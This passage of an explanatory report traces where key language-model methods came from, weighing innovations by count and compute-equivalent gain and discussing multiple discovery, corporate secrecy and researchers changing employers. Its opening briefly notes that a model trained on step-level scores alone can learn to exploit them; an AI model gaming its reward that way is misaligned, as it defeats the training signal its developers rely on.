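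Researchers have also returned to the ideas DeepSeek dropped. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into training with verifiable rewards and beat the previous best small models (1.5 billion parameters) by only 1.25 percentage points on average. *VeriGate* (2026) combines step-level scores with an automatic check, because a model that trains on the scores alone can learn to exploit them.

### Does the training create new ability?

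Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts, training might raise that to 60, but if it never solves the problem, there is no success to reinforce. Researchers test for new ability with a measure called pass@k, which gives a model many attempts (k) at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

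*DeepSeekMath* found in 2024 that GRPO improved the results of majority voting but not pass@k, and concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental abilities. In April 2025 Yue and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, found the same pattern across several models and types of tasks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* agrees, describing RL in its subtitle as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning".

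Nvidia researchers disagreed in May 2025. In *ProRL*, they trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the results. Its experiments used artificial problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen before. Reinforcement learning added new ability only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do.

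The evidence so far suggests that most of the gain comes from drawing out existing ability, though training can add some new ability under the right conditions. DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Drawing it out still improves scores far more than asking an ordinary model repeatedly. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while R1 scored 79.8 percent with a single attempt. The quality of the starting model may also explain why these gains came when they did. STaR rewarded correct answers in 2022, but its 6-billion-parameter model produced few correct solutions to hard problems, whereas V3 could solve about one AIME problem in six before R1-Zero's training began.

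## How do the contributions compare when they are counted and weighed?

In a 2023 count, Google originated 14 of 26 innovations behind large language models. A count gives the transformer the same weight as a small change to a training algorithm, so researchers have also tried to measure how much computation each innovation saves. One study attributes 88 percent of the gains in pre-training between 2012 and 2023 to two innovations, Google's transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule. Alphabet owned both laboratories, so innovation looks much more concentrated in one company when contributions are weighed than when they are counted. But the weights leave out post-training and much of what universities and chip companies contributed.

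### A count of 26 innovations

The simplest count covers the six best-known methods. Google first described the transformer and chain-of-thought prompting, and shares credit for mixture-of-experts with the Jagiellonian University. OpenAI shares credit for scaling laws with Johns Hopkins and for RLHF with DeepMind. DeepSeek and Moonshot share credit for reinforcement learning for reasoning. Splitting shared credit equally gives Google 2.5 of the six, OpenAI 1, and five other organizations 0.5 each. Six methods are too few to support firm conclusions, especially since the count includes only well-known ones.

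Cottier and colleagues worked from a longer list. They took innovations from a survey of large language models, traced each to the earliest publication that introduced it, and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models used it. Each of their 26 innovations had at least one company affiliation and appeared in at least one of the ten models.

| Company | Innovations originated | Adoptions in the ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
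|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

To separate influential innovations from minor ones, we can count how many of the ten models adopted each one. This hardly changes the comparison between companies, because each company's innovations were adopted by about four models on average.

The other four innovations are DeepMind's Chinchilla rule and its A2C reinforcement learning algorithm, the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology's way of marking word order, and Nvidia and Baidu's method for training with less precise numbers. DeepMind also co-wrote the RLHF paper, which the table counts as OpenAI's. Google or DeepMind therefore contributed to 17 of the 26 innovations.

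A company's paper count is a poor guide to its place in this ranking. The same study's publication data, from 2010 to mid-2023, include 14,550 AI papers from Microsoft, 10,094 from Google and 163 from OpenAI, the fewest of the 23 companies compared. Yet OpenAI ranked second in innovations, and none of the 26 came from Microsoft.

### How far to trust the count

The entries on the list vary in size. The 2017 transformer paper supplies three of them: the general design, the encoder-decoder version, and the sine and cosine pattern that marks word order. Google's 2018 paper on writing Wikipedia articles supplies two more. If each paper counts once, Google has 11 of 23.

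Another entry has the wrong origin. Cottier and colleagues credit instruction tuning to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022, although Google had published FLAN six months earlier. They also count Google's PaLM as an adopter of instruction tuning because Google later made a version called Flan-PaLM, so their totals treat Google's work on its own method as adoption of OpenAI's. Moving this entry to Google and counting each paper once gives Google 12 of 23 and OpenAI 4.

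The choice of models probably helped Google too. Four of the ten came from Google or DeepMind (PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and AlphaCode) and none from OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about how they worked. Developers tend to use their own methods, so a sample without OpenAI's models probably understates how often developers adopted OpenAI's innovations.

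OpenAI's second place also depends on counting "prompting for in-context learning" as a method. This is the practice, from the GPT-3 paper, of putting a few worked examples before a question. Some readers might call it a discovery about GPT-3 instead. Without this entry, Meta would move ahead of OpenAI, so it accounts for at least 7 of OpenAI's 19 adoptions.

The study leaves out purely academic work, such as the training algorithm Adam, so it provides little evidence about universities. The list also ends in June 2023, before DeepSeek had published anything. Cottier and colleagues advise particular caution about these results and call some of their choices "somewhat arbitrary". Still, Google's lead over other companies is large enough that correcting for all of these problems would not erase it.

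### The parts inside two open-weight models

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked backwards from finished models to catalogue 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. He included university research and engineering methods, both of which are scarce on the earlier list. Thirteen of the 36 only speed up the calculation, reduce its memory use or spread it over more chips, without changing the model's mathematics.

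Most of these parts are little known outside the field. The table lists twelve, with the organizations named on the original papers. The last column gives Barnett's estimate of the computation used in each paper's experiments. His catalogue omits Adam but includes its successor, AdamW.

| Part | What it does | Organizations | Year | Research FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adapts the size of each parameter's changes during training | Amsterdam, Toronto | 2014 | – |
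| Byte-pair encoding | Builds a vocabulary of word pieces | Edinburgh | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | Applies weight decay separately from Adam's other changes | Freiburg | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Tensor parallelism | Splits the matrices in a layer across chips | Nvidia | 2019 | 7.0 × 10²² |
| ZeRO | Divides training data structures among chips instead of copying them to each | Microsoft | 2019 | Negligible |
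| RMSNorm | Simplifies layer normalization | Edinburgh, Zurich | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| SwiGLU | Improves the small network after attention | Google | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Rotary embeddings | Mark word order by rotating queries and keys | Zhuiyi Technology | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory | Stanford, Buffalo | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
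| Grouped-query attention | Lets several attention heads share keys and values | Google | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | Meta, École des Ponts, Paris-Saclay | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

Some of these ideas are simple. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often. In a text full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", it might merge "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", so that "low" becomes one token. A model can then handle a word it has never seen by breaking it into familiar pieces.

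Rotary embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The match between a query at position 7 and a key at position 4 depends on the three positions between them, just as it would at positions 107 and 104. The 2017 transformer marked each position separately, which made distances between words harder to learn.

Modern chips calculate much faster than they move data in and out of their main memory, so they spend much of their time during ordinary attention waiting for data (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*). FlashAttention addresses this by working through the calculation in small blocks, and it gets the same result two to four times as fast.

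Neither developer could have built its model using only its own inventions. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, 5 were DeepSeek's. He thinks this count may overstate the company's share, because developers are more likely to cite their own work. By his classification, 22 of the 36 innovations came only from the United States, 6 from China, and 6 from Britain, Canada, Germany or Singapore. The other 2 were shared by American and European researchers.

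About half of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. A similar share would have been possible on the equivalent of eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. These figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts, earlier work that each innovation built on, or later tests in larger models. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the typical amount grew about 2.5-fold each year.

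The amount of compute used in research does not indicate how important the resulting innovation is. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while those on multi-token prediction used almost 10,000 times as much.

### The academic share

Universities look more important in the table than in Barnett's full catalogue. Five of the table's twelve parts are purely academic, but he classifies only 7 of the catalogue's 36 that way, or 19 percent. Six of the seven required less computation than GPT-2. The exception is a 2024 study of training data, which used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

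The nineteen percent figure understates academic involvement. Barnett assigns each innovation to either industry or academia, so he counts DeepSeekMoE as industrial, although its paper also lists three Chinese universities. His list also covers finished components and leaves out their precursors. It includes the transformer, for example, but not the earlier attention mechanism from Montreal and Bremen.

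*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sectors more broadly, using papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Purely academic teams wrote most of the papers. But among papers from 2015, those from purely industrial teams were 74 percent more likely to be in the most-cited tenth. Mixed teams did even better, although that advantage disappeared when the comparison adjusted for field and team size.

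Academic papers scored higher on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual each paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for industrial teams. Industrial teams also tended to cite other industrial teams, while academic teams cited both groups more evenly. But an unusual set of references is weak evidence of a useful new idea, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

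Liang and colleagues also examined 173 notable language and vision models, each with at least 1,000 citations and use in large projects. Universities still produced most of the leading models around 2012, but in 2022 industrial teams produced 25 and academic teams 2. The selection criteria favour large-scale demonstrations, which few universities could afford by 2022.

The six best-known methods only partly fit this division, since companies also produced important precursors, such as Baidu's work on learning curves.

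### How to weigh an innovation

Researchers compare the sizes of innovations using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the computation needed for the same performance. For example, if an old design needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain is 5.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured such gains by training small models with and without particular innovations. Six of the seven researchers were at MIT. The team started with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, and also trained 2017-style transformers and transformers with current components.

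The researchers found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. They assumed that no model could get its loss below 1.9, and measured how quickly the part above that level shrank with computation C. It fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for current transformers, so ten times the computation cut it by about 14 percent for LSTMs and 19 percent for transformers. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach one loss level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the computation that developers typically used in 2017, the ratio was about 77.

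For most later improvements to the transformer, the gain varied little across the sizes tested. Rotary embeddings had a gain of 1.44 over the 2017 way of marking word order, SwiGLU 1.17 over the function it replaced, and moving normalization earlier in each layer 1.87.

These gains cannot simply be multiplied together and divided among their inventors, because parts developed to work together can seem more valuable when a test replaces only one of them. When Gundlach and colleagues changed four components of a current transformer back to their 2017 versions, the individual gains predicted a combined difference of 3.55, but the actual difference was 1.33. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

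### Two innovations with 88 percent of the gain

By extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. They divide this gain among a 2017 transformer sized by OpenAI's mistaken scaling rule, the switch to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, and everything else they included.

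The factors multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each innovation's share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total. The transformer's factor is 352 and the total is 3,360, so its share is 2.55/3.53, or 72 percent.

| Source of gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
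| All other innovations | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Most of the remaining factor of 2.6 is an assumed doubling from mixture-of-experts, for which Google shares the credit. When mixture-of-experts is added to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, Alphabet's laboratories account for about 97 percent of the innovations by weight, compared with 17 of 26 by count.

The split between Google and DeepMind is less certain than their combined share. Gundlach and colleagues calculated Chinchilla's gain using the faulty constants DeepMind published. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, the calculation gives a factor of about 2.4 for Chinchilla and about 550 for the transformer, but the combined share stays at 88 percent. The calculation also assumes that developers followed OpenAI's rule and then switched to DeepMind's, but for many models outsiders don't know which rule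 the developers used.

The total is much less certain than the shares. The largest test transformer had 29 million parameters, and its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND approximation. The 2023 estimate extends the trend to about 65,000 times as much computation. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Across that range, the transformer and Chinchilla together still account for most of the gain.

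The tests could have understated or overstated the transformer's contribution. The researchers used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably understates its advantage, because recurrent networks have more trouble with long texts. But developers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

Even if the 72 percent figure is accurate, it includes the benefit of attention, because the LSTM in the comparison had no attention mechanism. University researchers had introduced attention three years before the transformer. The study compares finished designs, so it cannot separate what Google's researchers added from what they took from earlier work.

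### Why other studies give the transformer less

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of DeepMind's formula to published results from 231 language models instead of running new experiments. Their version assumes that effective model size and effective data size each grow by a constant percentage a year as methods improve. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold.

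Ho and colleagues find that the transformer lowers the part of the loss that better models can reduce by 4.6 percent. Loss falls so slowly with computation that an older design would need about 7.2 times as much computation to match it, though the range is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7. They calculate the transformer's share as log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20 percent.

Sanderson and colleagues used a third approach, calculating gains from results in the original papers. For the transformer, they compared the computation Google reported in 2017 with that of earlier translation systems.

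| Study | Basis | Transformer | Mixture-of-experts | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published results of 231 models | 7.2 | – | 2 to 4 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Results in original papers | 20 to 50 | 7 to 11 | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 352 | 2, from earlier studies | 3.7 |

Much of the disagreement over the transformer comes from scale. Sanderson and colleagues' figure applies to the translation models of 2017 and is close to the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the same period. Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer lowered loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage actually grew with scale, their estimate of general yearly improvement would include much of that growth. Some versions of their model that let the effect of scale change over time fitted the data about as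 well, so published results alone cannot settle the matter.

Ho and colleagues caution that they never directly observed a gain as large as 22,000, and that their method cannot separate better algorithms from better training data. They add that newer methods tended to appear in larger models, which makes the effects of method and size hard to tell apart. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note in which Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress roughly tenfold.

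The highest mixture-of-experts estimate, 11, comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which also differed in many other ways, including their chips. Sanderson and colleagues consider the estimate of 7 from Google's Switch Transformer more reliable. Using 7 instead of 2 in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction would lower the transformer's share to about 63 percent but leave Alphabet's combined share at around 97 percent, because Google introduced both the transformer and mixture-of-experts.

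Innovations also explain only part of the improvement in language models. Ho and colleagues estimate that larger models and more data account for 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance, and better methods for 5 to 40 percent. Between 2014 and 2023, the computation used to train leading models grew about a million-fold.

### What the weights miss

Compute-equivalent gain leaves out some essential work. FlashAttention makes training faster but does not reduce the number of operations, so its formal gain is 1 and its share is zero. The same applies to ZeRO and tensor parallelism, which spread a large model over many chips. Stanford, Buffalo, Microsoft and Nvidia therefore get no credit for these methods, although training today's largest models would be much slower or impossible without them.

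Gundlach and colleagues also left tokenizers and training data out of their total because the evidence was too uncertain. An inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68 percent, according to one study they cite, and a better dataset might save up to two-thirds of the computation. Universities contributed to both areas, and Edinburgh's contributions included byte-pair encoding, a tokenization method.

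The result also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues' series of improving transformers gains about 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with the LSTM, but stays ahead by a constant factor of 2 when compared with a current transformer without mixture-of-experts layers. The starting point also affects how much credit each organization gets. If the comparison starts with a 2017 transformer sized by OpenAI's rule, the total gain is only a factor of about 9.6, and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule accounts for nearly 60 percent of it.

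None of these totals includes post-training, where OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did much of their best-known work. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. If that factor belonged in the same calculation, it would account for about 22 percent of the enlarged total, and the transformer's share would fall to 56 percent.

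Human feedback could carry even more weight. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had used about 135 times as much computation in pre-training. By that measure, InstructGPT's training was worth more than a hundredfold increase in pre-training computation. This figure isn't comparable to the transformer's 352, which is based on how well a model predicts text, and no published study puts the two on a common scale.

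## Would other organizations have found the same ideas, and how did the ideas spread?

For five of the six methods, another team published something similar within about four months of the first statement, so other organizations would probably have found most of these ideas before long. But the short gaps are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the teams read the same papers, hired one another's researchers and sometimes knew that a rival had already succeeded. Since 2023, several leading companies have published much less about their methods, which makes it harder for rivals to learn from them and for outsiders to establish who invented what.

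### Multiple discovery

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives the example of the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in formulas for sums of powers. They were published in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Merton thought such cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. In a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he made the stronger claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once need a special explanation.

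Merton qualified this claim, warning that if a funder supported only one project or very few, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for some time. Histories of multiple discoveries usually leave out people who worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many capable researchers a problem needs.

A simple probability model illustrates his point. Suppose that researchers work independently and that an idea has λ successful discoverers on average in a given period. The probability of exactly k discoverers is then

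P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If λ is 1, at least one person finds 63 percent of the ideas, and two or more people find 26 percent. If there are half as many researchers and λ falls to 0.5, they find only 39 percent of the ideas in the same period. Multiples can therefore be common in a field that would still lose a great deal from having fewer researchers.

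Real multiples do not fit this model well. With λ at 1, the model predicts five or more discoverers for fewer than 1 percent of discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined Merton's 264 historical cases, a later collection of 1,434 cases and two modern datasets, and found that large multiples were more common in all four than a Poisson distribution predicts. They conclude that discoverers do not act independently, though they still consider breakthroughs inevitable under the right conditions. Another possible explanation is that some ideas are much easier to find than others, which would make large multiples common even among researchers who never communicate.

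Near-simultaneous papers can also share sources. To build one of their datasets, Li and colleagues grouped influential papers by the earlier work that each one cited and largely replaced, so all the papers in a group had a source in common. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently in 1953, the same year as Watson and Crick's paper. But Watson and Crick had drawn on X-ray data from Franklin's work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 prominent candidates its researchers checked by hand were simultaneous discoveries, but 30 of those 64 came from authors who had spread one finding across several papers.

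Whitty describes how a published "unlocking idea" can set off several independent discoveries. In 2013, for example, Zhang and Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers that both depended on a 2005 breakthrough by three other mathematicians. Whitty also suggests that simultaneous discovery is less likely when it requires "big machinery" that few people can use. He means long and difficult theorems, but large computing clusters could have the same effect in AI.

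### How close the nearest rivals were

The table compares the first statement of each method with the nearest work by another team. "Earlier" and "later" are relative to the date of the first statement.

| Method | First statement | Nearest work by another team | Gap | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | Facebook's convolutional translator, May 2017 | 1 month earlier | Yes, but a different design |
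| Mixture-of-experts | Google and Jagiellonian University, January 2017 | McGill University's network with parts that switch on and off, November 2015 | 14 months earlier | Yes, but only part of the idea |
| Scaling laws | OpenAI and Johns Hopkins, January 2020 | MIT-led formula for size and data, September 2019 | 4 months earlier | Probably, but both followed Baidu |
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | Deep TAMER, September 2017 | 3 months later | Largely, but less practical |
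| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google, January 2022 | Scratchpads, Google and MIT, November 2021 | 2 months earlier | No, the teams shared an author |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 4 months earlier | Partly, since both knew of o1 |

The Google team had written its design document for the transformer in 2016, so it did not get the idea from Facebook's May 2017 paper. Both teams wanted to replace recurrent networks but reached different solutions, and Facebook's paper does not show that Facebook would soon have built a transformer. The attention mechanism is a better example of multiple discovery. Within two months of the 2014 paper that introduced it, DeepMind and Facebook each published a network that used a related method to look up information in a memory.

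Mixture-of-experts had no close rival. The McGill researchers switched parts of small networks on and off but did not build anything like Google's layer with thousands of experts. Facebook published its own version, Hash Layer, more than four years after Google's paper. Nobody had a reason to reinvent the method once Google had published it, so later work like Facebook's shows how quickly the idea spread but not how soon someone else would have found it. The best evidence about independent discovery comes from projects that were already under way when an idea was first published.

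OpenAI's scaling study involved many training runs, so it was probably under way when the MIT group published its formula. Both groups drew on Baidu's 2017 paper, and Dario Amodei had worked at both Baidu and OpenAI. Deep TAMER is one of the clearer cases of independence, because it came from a separate line of research that began in Texas in 2008. But it required a person to watch the program continuously, so it might not have led to a method suitable for language models.

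A more independent precursor to chain-of-thought prompting than the scratchpad paper came from players of AI Dungeon, who apparently noticed the effect 18 months before Google's paper. Merton points out that a discovery can go unnoticed until someone makes it again, so repeated discovery improves the chances that other scientists will hear of it. The players' discovery may be an example, although nobody has established whether Google's researchers knew about it.

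DeepSeek and Moonshot did not copy each other's papers, but OpenAI's influence on them is harder to judge. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1, and it released a preview of a reasoning model only ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It may have been close to the full method, or it may have put far more computation into an existing project because of o1. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic released one in February 2025. Neither company explained its training in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether it had found the method itself, worked it out from o1 or learned about it from new employees. News reports about an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* had also appeared from November 2023 onward.

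### Publication, and the turn to secrecy

The transformer spread quickly because Google published a paper describing the design and released the code. Google applied for patents, mainly to defend itself against other companies' claims, and did not try to stop rivals from using the design. OpenAI published GPT-1 twelve months after the transformer paper, and Google published BERT four months after that.

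Companies publish research partly because scientists care about getting credit, which usually requires publication. Merton argued that this reward for originality leads scientists to keep their early work secret so that nobody can overtake them, then rush to publish so that they can claim priority. A company selling the results has a stronger reason to stay secret, because a published method also helps its competitors.

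That reason became more important after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to the *Washington Post*, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, told his staff in February 2023 that they could share their discoveries only after Google had turned them into products. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next month. Its technical report left out the model's architecture, size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

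The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and made it harder to get approval to publish. One researcher there told the newspaper he could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. The company said its policies still allowed its teams to publish.

Six months is longer than the gap to the nearest rival for five of the six methods. Under such a rule, a laboratory that made a discovery first could easily be second to publish it. The delay would also slow everyone who might build on the work. If Google had held back the transformer paper for six months, OpenAI would not have seen it until December 2017, only six months before it published GPT-1.

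DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia still publish detailed reports on their models, so the origins of recent mixture-of-experts designs are much clearer for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Researchers who changed employers

Papers usually describe what worked, but a researcher who joins a rival also knows which experiments failed, which small adjustments made a method work, and which problems the former employer thought were worth pursuing. Employees may not take code or trade secrets with them, but it is hard to stop them from using their judgment. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

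The eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had all left Google by 2024. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which develops language models for businesses. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar founded Adept and later Essential AI. Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, and Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, where he worked on its reasoning models. The other two founded companies outside language models, one in biotechnology and one in blockchain.

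Anthropic's founders took even more directly relevant experience with them in 2021. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had co-written the first RLHF paper, OpenAI's scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who were listed first on the scaling laws paper, were also founders. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Claude 2, released in 2023, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fifth of their estimate for GPT-4 and more than half of the figure for Google's PaLM 2. Anthropic also needed investors and chips to catch up that fast, but its founders did not have to learn how to train a large model from papers.

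The three founders of the French company Mistral brought expertise from two rivals in 2023. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind, where he co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's Llama models. By the end of that year, Mistral had released Mixtral, which used Google's mixture-of-experts approach. The basic design was available in published papers.

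Shazeer has changed employers more than once. He co-wrote the papers that introduced the transformer and modern mixture-of-experts, and he was the sole author of the paper that introduced SwiGLU. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, writes that Shazeer left Google in 2021, frustrated by how slowly it was turning its chatbot into a product. Google rehired him in 2024 through a deal to license Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. He then co-led the development of Google's Gemini models.

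In June 2026, Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Shazeer would lead its research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind on predicting protein shapes, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Neither man had publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote about it. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google DeepMind was bureaucratic and risk-averse, and other former employees have said its researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power.

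The $2.7 billion also paid for a technology licence and brought back some of Shazeer's colleagues, so it does not measure the value of his knowledge alone. Still, it suggests that Google could not get everything it wanted from published papers.

### Released models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, measure what each part does, and train it further. For example, ByteDance and Tsinghua University used a model from Alibaba to improve on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, so they didn't have to pre-train their own. Ideas can spread even from a closed model if people can experiment with it, as Kojima and colleagues did through OpenAI's service. Developers can also train on a rival model's answers.

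Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. The figure measures how long it takes to match a level of performance, which a developer can do without discovering the methods behind it. The developer might use a different method, spend more on computation or imitate the stronger model's answers. Companies also wait a while before releasing new models, so the lag behind their best internal models could be longer.

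### Two ways to read the short gaps

Someone might conclude from the table that no single organization was essential. If rivals were only about four months behind, losing one source of ideas would delay progress by about four months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if all progress in methods were delayed by four months, developers would need about 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same performance on the same date, which would be expensive but would not prevent progress.

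The other reading is that rivals made their discoveries close together in time because they published and competed. The transformer team and its rivals at Facebook both used attention, OpenAI and the MIT group both built on Baidu's learning curves, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both had o1 as a target. Competition may also have made researchers work harder. Merton cites a survey of eminent American scientists in which rivalry was the most common motive after curiosity. If so, merging the rivals would remove much of what kept them close, and the past gaps between them would not reliably predict how long the next discovery would take.

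Since 2023, the leading American companies have published far less about their models, yet open-weight models still trail the frontier by only about four months. Rivals evidently do not need full publication to stay close. This is only a partial test, though, because they can still learn by hiring each other's researchers, studying the models that some developers release, and seeing what a competitor's product does. Merging the competitors would restrict more of these ways to learn than secrecy has. For example, a researcher whose manager turned down an idea could not take it to another company.

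On this evidence, removing one laboratory from a crowded field would probably delay most ideas by only months. Merging most of the laboratories could cause longer delays, because the short gaps arose when many laboratories were competing. Some delays were long even with many competitors. Mixture-of-experts had no close rival, and it took 26 months for anyone to publish a correction to OpenAI's scaling rule.

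### Why recent origins are hard to establish

Cottier and colleagues could trace innovations through publications because developers of large models up to early 2023 usually said which methods they used and cited the sources. That approach would not work for the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026, because their developers often name a general technique, such as reinforcement learning, without giving the details that distinguish one version from another.

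The public record is biased toward organizations that publish. When DeepSeek describes a new way to balance the load across a model's experts, it gets the credit, even if Google or OpenAI had used the same method privately a year earlier. Claims of earlier private use are hard to check. For example, OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training method for outsiders to compare it with DeepSeek's in detail.

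A real discovery may do little for other researchers if it isn't published. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results in his private papers. Other people later made the same discoveries without his help, including Ohm's law of electrical current, which Georg Ohm published in 1827, more than 40 years after Cavendish's experiments.

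Ideas are even harder to trace when researchers move between companies. If OpenAI adopts a new architecture under Shazeer, outsiders may not know whether the idea came from his work at Google, from OpenAI's existing staff or from their collaboration. Some evidence may emerge later through patents, court cases and interviews. But patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so those from late 2025 would not normally appear until 2027, and companies do not patent methods they would rather keep secret.

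## What do economics and history say about merging research efforts?

Economists have argued since the 1950s that when nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, trying several at once can be cheaper as well as faster. A single organization can do this, as the Manhattan Project did when it built the atomic bomb. But research increased after the American telephone monopoly broke up and fell after European drug companies merged, which suggests that separate competitors usually do more research.

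### Why it can pay to try several approaches at once

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, worked out the argument for parallel projects as part of RAND's research for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found the case clearest when the technical advance is large, the best approach is uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

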